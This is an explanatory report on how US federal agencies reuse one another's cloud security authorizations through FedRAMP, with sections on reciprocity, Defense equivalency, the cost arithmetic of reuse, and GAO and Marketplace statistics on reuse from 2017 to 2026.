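# Reusing Security Authorizations Across US Agencies, FedRAMP Equivalency for Defense Contractors, and Shared AI Evaluations

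## What a security authorization is and what reusing one means

In the United States government, a security authorization is a senior official's signed decision to let an information system run and to accept the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. It is usually called an authorization to operate (ATO), and the official who signs it is called the authorizing official. Federal policy requires one for every system before it goes into service, except for national security systems, which have their own rules.

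Dozens of federal agencies may rent the same cloud service, such as email or storage, from one company. If each agency assesses the service from scratch, the company goes through the same assessment dozens of times, and someone has to pay for each one. The General Services Administration runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to avoid this duplication. Since 2011, FedRAMP has worked on the premise that one standardized assessment of a cloud service can serve many agencies. An agency that bases its own authorization on such an assessment is reusing it.

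The question of how far one organization can rely on another's assessment extends beyond FedRAMP. It comes up when a defense contractor wants to keep government data in a commercial cloud, and when several governments want to rely on one test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Each case has a relying party, meaning anyone who bases a decision on someone else's assessment.

### Evidence and signature

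A security authorization involves two steps that are easy to confuse. In the assessment, an assessor reads the documents, tests the system and records what works and what does not. In the authorization itself, an official reads that evidence, decides whether the remaining risk (the residual risk) is acceptable, and is accountable for the decision. Factual findings, such as whether the backups restore, should be the same for every organization, but whether the residual risk is acceptable depends a great deal on what an organization plans to use the system for and what it could lose.

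Federal law leaves the authorization decision with each agency. The main statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). Under the U.S. Code section *Federal agency responsibilities*, the head of each agency must provide protection "commensurate with the risk and magnitude of the harm" that a breach or an outage could cause. This duty extends to systems that a contractor runs on the agency's behalf, so an agency that hires a cloud company remains responsible for protecting them.

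The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies, turned this duty into a procedure in Circular A-130, *Managing Information as a Strategic Resource* (2016). Each agency must designate senior federal officials who explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation. These authorizing officials must either oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work the system supports. Only federal personnel may serve in this role, so neither the cloud provider nor the assessor can sign the authorization.

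Under the Circular, accepting a system's risk is a personal decision by the authorizing official. When that official leaves, the successor reviews the existing documents and signs a new decision if willing to accept the risk they describe. Otherwise, the successor can set new conditions or start a reauthorization. This applies even when the system and the evidence have not changed. Since acceptance of risk does not pass automatically from one official to the next in the same post, there is little reason to expect it to pass automatically between departments.

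In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP complained that "far too many people" took a FedRAMP authorization for a blanket acceptance of risk across the whole government, which it never was. FedRAMP grants no ATO and accepts no risk on any agency's behalf. Partly to end the confusion, in 2026 it renamed its authorizations "certifications" and replaced the Low, Moderate and High labels on cloud services with Classes A to D, of which Class C is closest to the old Moderate. The classes measure how much information a provider must share and how often it must report, although buyers could easily mistake them for security grades.

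### What the official reads

The basic unit of this work is the control, a single safeguard. Controls can be technical, such as requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in, or organizational, such as training staff to report incidents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, publishes the catalog of controls. An agency first rates its system as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm a failure would do, and then uses the matching baseline, the minimum set of controls for that level.

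Agencies must tailor the baseline to their mission and operating environment, adding some controls and substituting others, and must justify the changes in writing. Two agencies that apply the same NIST guidance can therefore arrive at different solutions, and OMB regards both as compliant. This latitude is sensible, but it gives a second agency a legitimate reason to doubt that the first agency's work fits its own case.

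For a cloud service, the evidence has traditionally come as an authorization package of four documents. The security plan describes the controls and how the provider has implemented them. The test plan describes how the assessor will check them, and the test report records the results. The remediation plan, officially called a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), lists known weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. Almost every package contains weaknesses, so officials generally have to authorize systems that still have some.

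The assessor is normally a third-party assessment organization (3PAO), an independent firm that FedRAMP recognizes for this purpose. The cloud provider hires and pays the assessor. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* explains that this arrangement spares taxpayers the burden of the initial assessment by putting it on the provider. The drawback is that the assessor earns its income from the companies it assesses. In guidance prepared for its 2026 rules, FedRAMP sensibly tells assessors to keep enough distance to challenge a provider's claims and to report disagreements plainly, but the provider still pays them.

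The 2026 rules changed some of these documents as well as their names. Where FedRAMP itself certifies a service, assessors no longer write a separate test plan or test report, and they no longer recommend for or against certification, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* page for assessors. Their findings go into a "security decision record" that the provider maintains. A list of accepted weaknesses replaces the provider's remediation plan. FedRAMP reasoned that providers had mostly used such plans to tolerate weaknesses for long periods. Agencies still keep remediation plans for their own systems, and an agency that sponsors a service for certification may still ask for the traditional test documents.

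A test report starts to go out of date the day the assessor finishes it, so providers and agencies keep checking controls, changes and new weaknesses after the ATO. This is called continuous monitoring. Under FedRAMP's traditional arrangement, the provider delivers the monitoring results every month, and each agency must decide whether it still accepts the risk.

### One storage service, two agencies

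Suppose a company sells a document-storage service that has been through FedRAMP. A farm agency wants to use it for planting guides and drafts of public bulletins, and a health agency wants to use it for patients' case files.

FedRAMP's *Reusing Authorizations for Cloud Products*, a guide from before the 2026 changes, describes how an agency reuses an authorization. Agency staff sign a nondisclosure agreement and get access to the cloud service's security package for 60 days. They review it, decide whether their data or mission requires anything more, and put the service through their agency's own authorization process. Once the agency has sent FedRAMP a copy of the signed ATO letter, its staff get permanent access so they can follow the monthly monitoring.

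The package includes a customer responsibility matrix, which separates the provider's work from the customer's. For the two agencies the division might look like this:

| Matter | Provider, once for both | Farm agency | Health agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and servers | Guards the premises and patches the machines | Nothing to configure | Nothing to configure |
| Sign-in | Accepts connections from a customer's identity system | Connects its staff directory | Connects its directory and limits each case file to the team that needs it |
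| Sharing | Offers links that outsiders can open | Leaves the links on, to circulate drafts among growers | Turns the links off |
| Logs | Records events and can export them | Exports sign-ins to its security monitors | Exports every opening of a file |
| Retention | Deletes files after a period the customer sets | Picks a period for drafts | Picks a period to suit medical records |

The agencies can share the work in the provider's column. A 3PAO has already tested the locks and the patching, and neither agency would learn much by testing them again. No earlier assessment could have covered the work in the other two columns, because it concerns settings that only the customer can control. FedRAMP's 2026 guide for agencies, *Initial Agency Authorization*, lists much the same tasks and adds protecting administrators' accounts and choosing encryption options. It also directs the agency to test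 whether, in its own setup, logs arrive, settings stay in place, and staff can carry out the recovery procedure. The agency-use rules of FedRAMP (2026) require the agency to read the provider's secure configuration guide and set the relevant options. A well-defended service can still leak case files if the health agency forgets to turn off public links. The agency's ATO therefore covers its own system and its use of the service, and another agency's ATO cannot replace it.

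The two agencies can also read the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. Suppose the package shows that a service uses encryption meeting the federal standard, FIPS 140, for the contents of files but not for their names. This gap is quite possible under the 2026 rules, because FedRAMP no longer assumes that all customer data and metadata are sensitive. It asks providers to document where they use such encryption so that each agency can compare that coverage with its intended use.

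The gap is harmless to the farm agency, since a file name like "soybean rust, draft 3" reveals nothing sensitive. At the health agency, a file name may contain a patient's name and diagnosis. Under Circular A-130, agencies should generally rate systems that hold personal information as moderate or high impact, and they must encrypt information at those levels both in storage and in transit. An exception is possible if encryption is technically infeasible or would demonstrably interfere with the agency's work, but the authorizing official must accept the risk and the agency's chief information officer must approve. Neither agency's official disputes the 3PAO's findings, but the farm agency's official signs, while the health agency's official, who has no good grounds for an exception, does not.

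The Circular allows for such differences. It calls reuse a "leveraged authorization" and encourages it whenever practicable. It also lists what the second agency should weigh: how old the results are, whether the operating environment differs, how much harm the information could do, and how much risk the agency tolerates. If personal information is involved, the agency must also consult its senior privacy official, who may call for further measures. All of these considerations except the age of the results depend on the second agency, so better testing by the 3PAO would not settle them.

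Instead of refusing the service, the health agency could name its files by number, a control it can adopt without anyone's permission. It could also ask the provider for more. Under the 2026 agency-use rules, an agency may require information or materials beyond what FedRAMP requires only if its head, or a delegate, finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may always ask for clarification. The limit follows from a legal presumption that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for any agency's authorization. That presumption applies to the evidence, and the agency still decides whether and how to use the service.

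### Reuse, reciprocity and equivalency

The farm agency reused an existing assessment by basing its own authorization on it. It didn't need an agreement with any other agency to do this.

NIST's online glossary defines *reciprocity* as an agreement among organizations to accept each other's security assessments, so that they can reuse system resources or share information. If the farm and health agencies had made such an agreement, each would have committed in advance to accept the other's test results as sound, but not to accept the other's risks, because the definition covers only assessments. Agencies can reuse a package without a reciprocity agreement, and signing one doesn't prevent them from continuing to test everything twice.

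NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) allows an agency that accepts another organization's package for a shared service to issue an "authorization to use" instead of a full ATO. This authorization can be as short as a statement accepting the risk, along with any events that should trigger a new review. It reduces paperwork and testing, but the official who signs it carries the same responsibility as one who signs an ATO.

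Equivalency is a Defense Department concept that concerns government data held by companies. Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified government information that law or policy requires its holders to protect. Defense contracts call much of it covered defense information. Contractors hold it because they need it to do their work, as when a company needs a drawing to machine an aircraft part. They keep it on systems they run for their own business rather than on an agency's behalf, so no authorizing official has approved those systems.

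If such a contractor wants to put its drawings in a cloud service that has no FedRAMP authorization, there is no FedRAMP assessment to reuse, so the service must meet a standard called equivalency instead. Under a Defense Department memo of December 2023, a service is equivalent when a 3PAO's assessment shows that it fully complies with the Moderate baseline and the provider gives the contractor a set of documents called the body of evidence. The department issues no finding of equivalency, and the contractor approves the service for its own use. Much of the evidence resembles a FedRAMP package, but no agency official reads it with a particular use in mind and formally accepts the risk, as an official did in the storage example.

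Companies also want reciprocity in the handling of sensitive federal data on contractors' systems. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group for technology firms, had pressed NIST to work with other agencies towards this.

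## 2011: one assessment meant to serve every agency

Before FedRAMP, each agency that rented a cloud service did its own security assessment, even if the company served all its customers from the same machines. FedRAMP's *Proposed Security Assessment and Authorization for U.S. Government Cloud Computing* (2010), a draft that a group of federal officials had spent 18 months preparing, argued that these separate assessments were redundant because a shared cloud gives every customer the same boundaries and protections.

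Agencies also interpreted the same law and NIST standards very differently, and many added their own requirements, some of which conflicted. For example, if one agency required every security patch to be installed within three days and another required a month's notice of any change, a provider could not satisfy both with a single service. Running a separate copy for each agency would eliminate much of the cloud's cost savings.

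The officials proposed to "authorize once, use many": agencies would share the results of one assessment, and each would check only the requirements unique to it. The need for shared assessments soon grew. According to FedRAMP's *Concept of Operations (CONOPS)* (2012), OMB adopted its Cloud First policy in December 2010, requiring agencies to use a cloud service whenever a secure, reliable and cost-effective one existed.

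### The memo of December 2011

The federal chief information officer turned the proposal into policy on December 8, 2011. *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011) required executive departments and agencies to use FedRAMP whenever they assessed or authorized a cloud service. They had to start from a common set of security requirements and write those requirements into their contracts. Every April 30, each agency had to send the chief information officer a list of the cloud services it thought could not meet the requirements, with reasons and proposed solutions.

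FedRAMP had few exceptions. An agency did not have to use FedRAMP for a private cloud that it ran in a federal building solely for its own organization. Services that agencies were already using or buying had two years from FedRAMP's opening in June 2012 to comply.

VanRoekel also had the General Services Administration set up a secure repository of authorization packages that agencies "can leverage", so reuse was optional. He required every agency to follow the same process but not to accept another agency's findings. He added that the memo did not displace agencies' existing legal responsibilities. An agency could apparently comply by putting an already authorized service through the whole process again. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024) rescinded the memo in July 2024.

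### The Board and the single agency

A cloud service could get its first authorization in two ways. One was through the Joint Authorization Board, made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the steps in *Cloud Security* (2024). The provider submitted a business case, and the Board decided whether to take it on. A 3PAO checked that the service was ready, then carried out a full assessment. The Board's reviewers read the resulting package in depth and sent back questions and problems to fix. If the Board was satisfied, it issued a provisional authorization.

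That authorization did not bind any other agency, and each agency still had to sign its own ATO. FedRAMP's *Get Authorized*, a 2020 guide for providers, described the authorization as "not a risk acceptance" but an assurance that the three departments had reviewed the system's risk and approved it.

The other route required the provider to find one agency, called the sponsor, that wanted the service. The provider hired a 3PAO to test it. The sponsor's staff reviewed the plans and results, told the provider what to fix, and drafted an ATO for their authorizing official to sign. FedRAMP then reviewed the package and listed the service as authorized. FedRAMP (2017) stressed to agencies that the sponsor's ATO covered only the sponsor's own data and use, so, like the Board's decision, it did not bind other agencies.

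A second agency still had reason to value the Board's work more than a sponsor's. In 2017, FedRAMP staff checked a sponsor's package only for completeness, while a Board package was also reviewed for accuracy and risk. More recent FedRAMP guidance adds a risk review for sponsored packages, but describes it as a check that the documents list every known weakness correctly. The original plan also had FedRAMP and the Department of Homeland Security monitor the services the Board had authorized, whereas FedRAMP tells sponsors that they need not monitor a service for agencies that adopt it later.

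The repository's early design was even more uneven. In 2012, FedRAMP planned to accept packages that no government official had judged, if an accredited 3PAO had done the testing. It would also accept packages from agencies that had used an unaccredited assessor, although the Board would not consider these. An agency using the repository therefore had to find out how much scrutiny each package had received before deciding how far to rely on it.

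### Reusing a package, step by step

The health agency that wants a storage service for its case files would begin at the FedRAMP Marketplace, a public list of authorized services. If the service isn't listed, the agency has no authorization to reuse and must pick another service or help get this one authorized. A listed service may be only partly authorized, so FedRAMP tells agencies in its 2026 guide to check which features and outside components the assessment covered. If the company added a tool for scanning paper records after the assessment, the authorization package may contain no evidence about it.

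Next, the agency requests the package. One form can cover several services, which helps an agency that is still comparing them. Access lasts 60 days, but FedRAMP will extend it by 30 days at a time on request. Packages for services at the High level can take longer to get. According to FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook*, the provider keeps the package in its own repository and controls access to it, so the agency has to wait for the provider as well as for FedRAMP.

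Reuse is most likely to fail during the review. If the agency's staff need one further control, the 3PAO can test that control alone, which FedRAMP calls a delta assessment. If they distrust the assessor or find the results too old, they may ask for much of the testing to be repeated. Under the 2011 memo, this was largely their choice. The 2026 rules require agencies to use the existing package and to justify extra demands.

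The agency must then configure its own side of the service, even if it trusts the package completely. Cloud.gov, a government-run hosting platform, tells its customers in *FedRAMP Moderate Authorization Process* that they can inherit or share about 60% of 323 controls. The customer is solely responsible for the other 130 or so and must also document its part of the shared ones. Cloud.gov still expects reuse to cut the wait for an ATO from months to weeks.

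The authorizing official now signs or declines to sign the ATO. Under FedRAMP's 2026 guide, the authorization should state the approved use, the information involved, any restrictions, and the conditions for continuing. One provider told GAO that turnover among authorizing officials had caused delays because each new official had to learn about the service.

After signing, the agency sends FedRAMP a copy of the letter so that FedRAMP can record the reuse. McLaughlin (2020) reported in *Reforming FedRAMP*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, that some agencies neglected to do this. FedRAMP's *Do Once, Use Many* (2020) reminded agencies to send the letter. The ATO is still valid without it, but FedRAMP will undercount reuse.

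Monitoring lasts as long as the agency uses the service. It includes monthly results from the provider and a new round of 3PAO testing every year. Each agency has to review these results for its own purposes, so twelve agencies could each end up reading the same report. FedRAMP recommends that agencies sharing a service form a group to divide the work.

### What reuse saves

Suppose a full assessment and review of a service takes F hours, a review of an existing package takes r hours, and N agencies want the service. If every agency does the full work, the total is NF hours. If the first agency does it and the others reuse its package, the total is F + (N − 1)r hours. To illustrate the savings, the table uses invented values of 1,000 for F, 100 for r and 12 for N.

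| What the 11 later agencies do | Calculation | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| All repeat the full work | 12 × 1,000 | 12,000 |
| All reuse the first assessment | 1,000 + 11 × 100 | 2,100 |
| Four repeat the work, seven reuse it | 5 × 1,000 + 7 × 100 | 5,700 |
| All reuse it, but each review takes 430 hours | 1,000 + 11 × 430 | 5,730 |

If all 11 later agencies reuse the assessment, they save 9,900 hours. Each agency that repeats the work loses F − r, or 900 hours, of that saving, so four of them lose 3,600 hours. In general, the share of the saving lost equals the share of later agencies that repeat the work, here 4 out of 11.

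Slow reviews can reduce savings as much as outright refusals. In the last row, every agency reuses the package and FedRAMP could report eleven reuses, but the agencies together work slightly more hours than if four of them had started from scratch. A count of reuses is a poor measure of savings unless someone also records how long the reviews took.

The saving also depends on how many agencies want the service. With two interested agencies instead of twelve, reuse cuts the total only from 2,000 hours to 1,100. If extra paperwork, for instance, made the standard assessment take nearly twice as long as an agency's own, that gain would disappear. FedRAMP's approach suits a general storage service much better than a specialized tool that one or two agencies need.

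The calculation leaves out the work each agency does on its own settings. That work is the same in every row, so including it would not change the number of hours saved, but it would make those hours a smaller share of the total.

### Who goes first

The totals do not show who does the work. The provider pays the 3PAO and writes most of the package, so the first agency does not bear the whole cost of F. In 2017, FedRAMP told agencies that sponsoring a service brought "no additional expense", since they only had to review what the provider gave them. In later guidance, FedRAMP conceded that the effort depends on the quality of the package. The sponsor reads the package first and, if it is unclear or inconsistent, has to send it back, perhaps several times, so later agencies get a corrected version.

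The agencies' own estimates also contradict the 2017 claim. GAO asked six large agencies what they had spent on sponsoring authorizations from 2020 to 2022, and five gave figures, covering 59 services. Nearly all the estimates fell between $69,000 and $400,000 per service. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported an average of about $380,000 across 27 services, and the Small Business Administration reported about $18,000 across two. The agencies counted costs differently, and two included the cost of authorizing their own systems, which they would have had to pay even when reusing a package. The figures therefore overstate the extra cost of sponsoring an authorization instead of reusing one, but that cost is unlikely to be zero.

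Providers reported much larger sums. Eight gave GAO estimates ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million, and some of those estimates excluded the provider's own labor. A company that spends this much needs several agencies to buy the service, but it can't sell to any of them until a first agency agrees to authorize it.

Each agency, meanwhile, has a reason to wait for another to sponsor a service, because it then only has to review a finished package. If it sponsors the service itself, most of the benefit goes to agencies that do not contribute to its budget, but if every agency waits, none of them gets the service. Four providers told GAO that agencies wanted to use their services but did not want the burden of sponsoring them. Five of the six agencies said that they lacked the money, staff or time to sponsor. In a FedRAMP survey for fiscal 2022, providers and assessors called the need for a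 sponsor a "major pain point". According to a 2024 draft memo from FSCAC, the federal committee that advises on FedRAMP, one participant thought that finding a sponsor was among the hardest parts of the process and, by then, the only way through it.

The Joint Authorization Board could have solved this problem, because three departments did the first review for every agency, but it never had the capacity. In 2020, FedRAMP aimed to give the Board only 12 providers a year. McLaughlin put its usual pace at about three a quarter and pointed out that many of its reviewers had other duties. According to GAO, 92 services were seeking authorization by either route in April 2023. At 12 a year, the Board would have needed more than seven years to review them all.

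The Board had so few places that it chose services many agencies wanted. Providers had to prove broad demand, and McLaughlin gives six federal customers as an example. This was a reasonable way to get the most reuse out of each review, but specialized and new services had to look for a sponsor. About 70% of first authorizations came through single agencies.

In his critique for ITIF, McLaughlin also argued that many agencies did not trust one another's ATOs. His main evidence was that, on average, nearly nine agencies were relying on each Board authorization, while fewer than three had reused each authorization that began with a single agency. He acknowledged that some of this gap could come from agencies buying niche services, but that explanation deserves more weight than he gave it. The Board picked services for their wide appeal, so they would probably have had more users even if agencies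 had trusted both kinds of authorization equally.

McLaughlin also found more direct evidence of distrust. Some agencies hesitated to use an authorization from another office in the same agency, and some questioned the 3PAO that a provider had chosen. An agency might also put a provider through the agency's own compliance software on top of FedRAMP. McLaughlin found signs of free riding too. Eight agencies had issued more than half of the first authorizations by agencies, although 70 agencies were using FedRAMP services. Large agencies would sponsor more services in any case because they buy more, but the imbalance fits the complaints GAO heard a few years later.

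The process was slow and expensive too. Virtru, which sells secure data-sharing tools, needed 20 months and $1.6 million to get an ATO from the Federal Communications Commission. A provider might have to fill in up to 33 documents totaling more than 1,000 pages. But FedRAMP got faster between 2015 and 2018, when the average time fell from 13 months to five and a half for a Board authorization and from 15 months to eight for an agency authorization.

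McLaughlin wanted Congress to double the Board to six chief information officers and fund more reviewers, so that it could take every service that met its criteria. This would have eased the shortage of sponsors. He also proposed that an agency should need an exemption from FedRAMP's office before it could make a provider prepare a separate package, which would have made the agency justify repeating the work. The government later took a different course on both. Young gave FedRAMP's director the power to authorize services without a sponsor, replacing the Board's route, and an agency that wants more than the existing package decides for itself whether its reason is good enough.

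## How often agencies have accepted each other's authorizations since 2017

No published figure shows how often agencies that consider an existing authorization end up relying on it. The available counts include only cases that ended in a signature, and they use different units. Reuse has clearly grown a great deal since 2017, but the totals are a poor guide to how much agencies trust one another.

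### The totals, 2017 to 2026

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) used FedRAMP's records on the 24 agencies subject to the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include every cabinet department. Between June 2017 and July 2019, these agencies' authorizations through FedRAMP rose from 390 to 926. Authorizations based on the Joint Authorization Board's reviews roughly doubled, from 155 to 317, while those that went through a single agency grew faster, from 235 to 609. The 609 include each sponsor's own first authorization, which involves no reuse, so the increase doesn't necessarily show rising trust between agencies. GAO's 2024 report put the total for the same 24 agencies at 1,478 in April 2023, about 60% more than in 2019.

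FedRAMP keeps a separate count of what it calls reuses. It gave a total in 2020, and the *FedRAMP Authorization Act*, the U.S. House of Representatives' 2022 bill to write the program into law, includes a later one. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, reported FedRAMP's totals for fiscal 2021 and 2022. Coalfire, a 3PAO, took the most recent total from the FedRAMP Marketplace in 2026 to show what share of the market it had assessed.

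| Date | Total | What the total covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | 390 | Authorizations at 24 agencies | GAO |
| July 2019 | 926 | Authorizations at the same agencies | GAO |
| May 2020 | Over 1,500 | Reuses of more than 180 products | FedRAMP |
| End of fiscal 2021 | Over 2,700 | Reuses of 239 providers' authorizations | U.S. House of Representatives |
| Fiscal 2022 | 4,573 | Reuses | ExecutiveGov |
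| April 2023 | 1,478 | Authorizations at the same 24 agencies | GAO |
| 2026 | 11,738 | Uses of a package, including by other cloud products | Coalfire |

The 4,573 reuses reported for fiscal 2022 are almost certainly a running total rather than one year's activity. ExecutiveGov's figure for fiscal 2021 was 2,864, close to the House's total through the end of that year. Brian Conrad, then FedRAMP's acting director, also spoke of more than 4,100 reuses to date, according to ExecutiveGov's *Brian Conrad on FedRAMP Automation Goals*.

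FedRAMP's 2020 numbers average about eight reuses per product, and the House's average about eleven per provider. The difference doesn't show that reuse increased, because one provider can sell several products. Nextgov's *Connolly pushing for new FedRAMP bill* (2019) reports that 115 companies had 143 authorized products in July 2019. At that ratio, 239 providers would have had nearly 300 products, with about nine reuses per product. The House may even have used "providers" to mean products, since GAO found only 300 authorized products a year and a half later.

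Based on GAO's totals, the average number of authorizations per product at the 24 agencies fell from about 6.5 in July 2019 to 4.9 in April 2023, because the number of products more than doubled while authorizations rose by only 60%. The decline is not necessarily a sign of distrust, since new products take time to find customers and many of them serve a narrow need.

It is also odd that FedRAMP's total for fiscal 2022 is three times GAO's total for the following April. Agencies outside GAO's 24 are mostly small, so they are unlikely to account for the whole gap. More likely, FedRAMP was also counting cloud products built on other cloud products, as Coalfire's total does. For example, if the document-storage company rents its servers from a larger cloud provider, it can rely on that provider's assessment for the buildings and machines instead of paying a 3PAO to test them again. This saves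 work, but it doesn't involve one agency accepting another's authorization.

### A few products account for much of the reuse

In May 2026, FedRAMP's Marketplace still listed the number of authorizations and reuses for each product. Most reused products had one fewer reuse than authorizations, as expected if each agency after the first counted as one reuse. Some had far more reuses, and the extra ones presumably came from other cloud products built on them. The table separates these extra reuses from the rest for the five products with the most reuses among about 320 of the newer listings.

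| Product | Authorizations | Reuses | Agencies after the first | Other reuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike Falcon | 36 | 89 | 35 | 54 |
| PagerDuty Operations Cloud | 1 | 64 | 0 | 64 |
| Box | 51 | 56 | 50 | 6 |
| Project Hosts GSS One on Azure | 8 | 43 | 7 | 36 |
| Qualtrics XM Platform | 36 | 35 | 35 | 0 |

PagerDuty, which alerts engineers when systems fail, had 64 reuses, the second most on the list, although only one agency had authorized it. Its reuses don't measure trust between agencies, and it belongs at the bottom of a list ranked by that trust.

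These five products accounted for about half of all the reuses in those 320 listings. About 200 of the listed products had at least one authorization, and some 140 of these had no reuses. Hardly any of the listed products had close to the average of eight or eleven reuses. The proportions for the whole Marketplace could differ, because newer products have had less time to attract a second agency and many of the largest cloud platforms joined FedRAMP earlier.

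This has since become harder to check. FedRAMP removed the reuse figures from the public Marketplace later in 2026, although it still tracks them internally, and product pages no longer name the authorizing agency. The catalog has grown quickly. FedRAMP (2025) counted just over 350 services in its first 13 years, while MeriTalk's *FedRAMP Hits 500 Authorized Cloud Services* reported 502 around the start of 2026.

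FedRAMP's data are weakest for the products it certified in the pilot of FedRAMP 20x, a faster certification route it announced in 2025. These products include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government. In a November 2026 blog post quoted in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026), FedRAMP claimed that agencies were already using these products widely but admitted that it "unfortunately lacks the necessary data at this time" to show this in the Marketplace. Every 20x product in the May 2026 listings had exactly one authorization and no reuses, which looks more like a default entry than a record of use. Agencies may well be using the products widely, but nobody outside FedRAMP can verify it.

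### Why there is no acceptance rate

Calculating an acceptance rate requires knowing how many times agencies considered an existing package and how many times they then relied on it. None of these totals includes the agencies that read a package and turned the service down. An authorization also counts as reuse even if the agency repeated most of the testing before signing it.

Even the count of signed authorizations is incomplete, because GAO's totals depend on letters that agencies sent to FedRAMP voluntarily. For its 2019 report, GAO examined ten systems at four agencies: the Department of Health and Human Services, the General Services Administration, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Agency for International Development (USAID). The agencies had sent FedRAMP authorization letters for the cloud services used in only three of the ten, which shows that an agency could use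 a service for years without sending the letter. The sample can't be used to estimate the share of authorizations that FedRAMP was missing across the government, because it was too small and GAO had picked the systems from a list of services that FedRAMP already knew these agencies were using.

The Defense Department once gave a figure that resembles an acceptance rate. In July 2019, its chief information security officer, Jack Wilmer, told a House subcommittee that the department had approved 140 cloud services and that only 20 had needed additional review, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Will Default To Trusting Other Agencies’ Cloud Security Assessments*. Existing assessments were therefore enough for 86% of the services it approved. But Wilmer did not say how many services the department had rejected or never taken up, so the share of all the services it considered could be much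 lower.

A 2018 GAO survey of the 24 agencies offers indirect evidence that they value work done by others. Of the 23 agencies that answered the question, 22 said that 3PAO assessments were beneficial, including 10 that called them very beneficial. Twenty-one agencies said that relying on the Board's authorizations was beneficial, mainly because it reduced the time and cost of reviewing packages. However, an agency could hold these opinions and still repeat part of the work.

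No one can calculate how much money reuse has saved across the 1,478 authorizations or 11,738 package uses. The cost estimates in GAO's 2024 report ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions and are hard to compare, partly because OMB had never told agencies which costs to record. They also cover only a service's first authorization, and calculating savings requires knowing what a second agency spends on reading a finished package.

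### Services that bypassed FedRAMP

Agencies have also used many cloud services without going through FedRAMP, which OMB required. In GAO's 2018 survey, 15 of the 24 agencies reported doing this. One used 90 such services, and the other 14 used a total of 157. Seven agencies used only FedRAMP-authorized services, and two did not answer. In a separate survey, 31 of the 47 cloud providers that responded reported that agencies had used some of their services without a FedRAMP authorization in fiscal 2017.

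In many of the cases officials described to GAO, there was no existing authorization to reuse, so these numbers do not measure how often agencies refused to trust one another. Two agencies could not find an authorized provider that met their needs. Another reported that providers would not pay for an authorization until enough federal customers wanted their service. One agency had issued its own authorization while a provider was still going through FedRAMP, and another believed its services counted as private clouds and were therefore exempt.

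GAO also blamed OMB, because OMB collected data on the authorized services that agencies used but not on the unauthorized ones. OMB replied that it had no way to enforce its FedRAMP guidance. GAO insisted that OMB could and should hold agencies to its policy.

By early fiscal 2023, nine agencies reported to OMB that they used unauthorized services, and 14 reported that they did not. The Defense Department's data were classified. The nine included the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP. The drop from 15 to nine may reflect better compliance, but agencies might also be more candid in GAO's survey than in a report to the office that sets the rule. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs both told GAO that they had used unauthorized services, yet neither was among the nine, though they may have been describing an earlier period. GAO found that OMB had not made sure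 that agencies' reports were complete and accurate. OMB and the General Services Administration designed a process to follow up with agencies in September 2023 but had not fully implemented it when GAO published its report in January 2024.

### Why agencies decline to reuse an authorization

The best public discussion of refusals was at the House Oversight Committee's *To the Cloud! The Cloudy Role of FedRAMP in IT Modernization* (2019), the July hearing at which Wilmer testified. Most witnesses agreed that FedRAMP had benefits, according to AFCEA's *Government Experts Tell Congress that FedRAMP Needs Some Work*. But FCW's *Connolly pushes for new bill to reform FedRAMP* (2019) reported that some companies told lawmakers many agencies still did not uniformly accept FedRAMP approvals.

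GAO counted 926 authorizations in the same month that Defense One described the sharing of authorizations up to then as "scant". With only 143 authorized products, no more than about 143 of these could have been the first for their product, so most relied on someone's earlier work. That is hard to reconcile with Defense One's description. The companies' complaint could still be right, because one agency might turn away a provider that had passed FedRAMP after several others had accepted it.

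Defense One gave two main reasons for agencies' reluctance to accept each other's authorizations. Agencies feared that the agency that first authorized a service had missed something, and their own requirements, standards and uses for the service were different. Better testing could address only the first reason. The health agency's objection to readable file names is an example of the second.

GAO's interviews suggest that the fear had some basis. Agency officials said the quality of packages varied, whether they came from the Board or a single agency, and that inconsistencies had forced some agencies to do additional work. An agency that has found gaps in one package has good reason to be more skeptical of the next. Officials also thought the Board's reviews took longer but were more detailed.

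Some agencies also had trouble accessing the evidence. At the time, access to a package lasted 30 days, which one official thought was too short for a proper review, although FedRAMP would renew it on request. Agencies could not freely download the files or load them into their own security software, and providers' nondisclosure agreements limited what staff could share with colleagues. In the same survey, nine of 23 agencies reported a moderate or major challenge with unclear information about how weaknesses were being fixed. It is reasonable for officials to ask the provider for more information if they cannot tell from a package whether a known weakness still exists.

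One agency told GAO that FedRAMP had made its data less secure, because moving to the cloud had left it with less control over the data and less insight into how it was protected. Eleven agencies thought their data had become more secure, and ten saw no change.

Personal accountability probably adds to the reluctance. If a reused service fails, the authorizing official who signed has to explain the decision, while the hours saved by not repeating the tests are spread across the agency. The official may therefore prefer to check too much. Neither GAO nor the press reports of the hearing measured how often this happens, but it would help explain why agencies could praise shared assessments and still ask for more.

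At the 2019 hearing, the Defense Department promised to make reuse its default. Wilmer said that within a month the department would issue a general authorization for every cloud service assessed at FedRAMP's Moderate baseline. Providers would no longer have to wait for a separate Defense authorization, and the department would not have to review 325 controls that FedRAMP had already covered. The promise applied only to data that the department could make public. For more sensitive data, the department kept its own requirements on top of FedRAMP's.

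### Reuse without review

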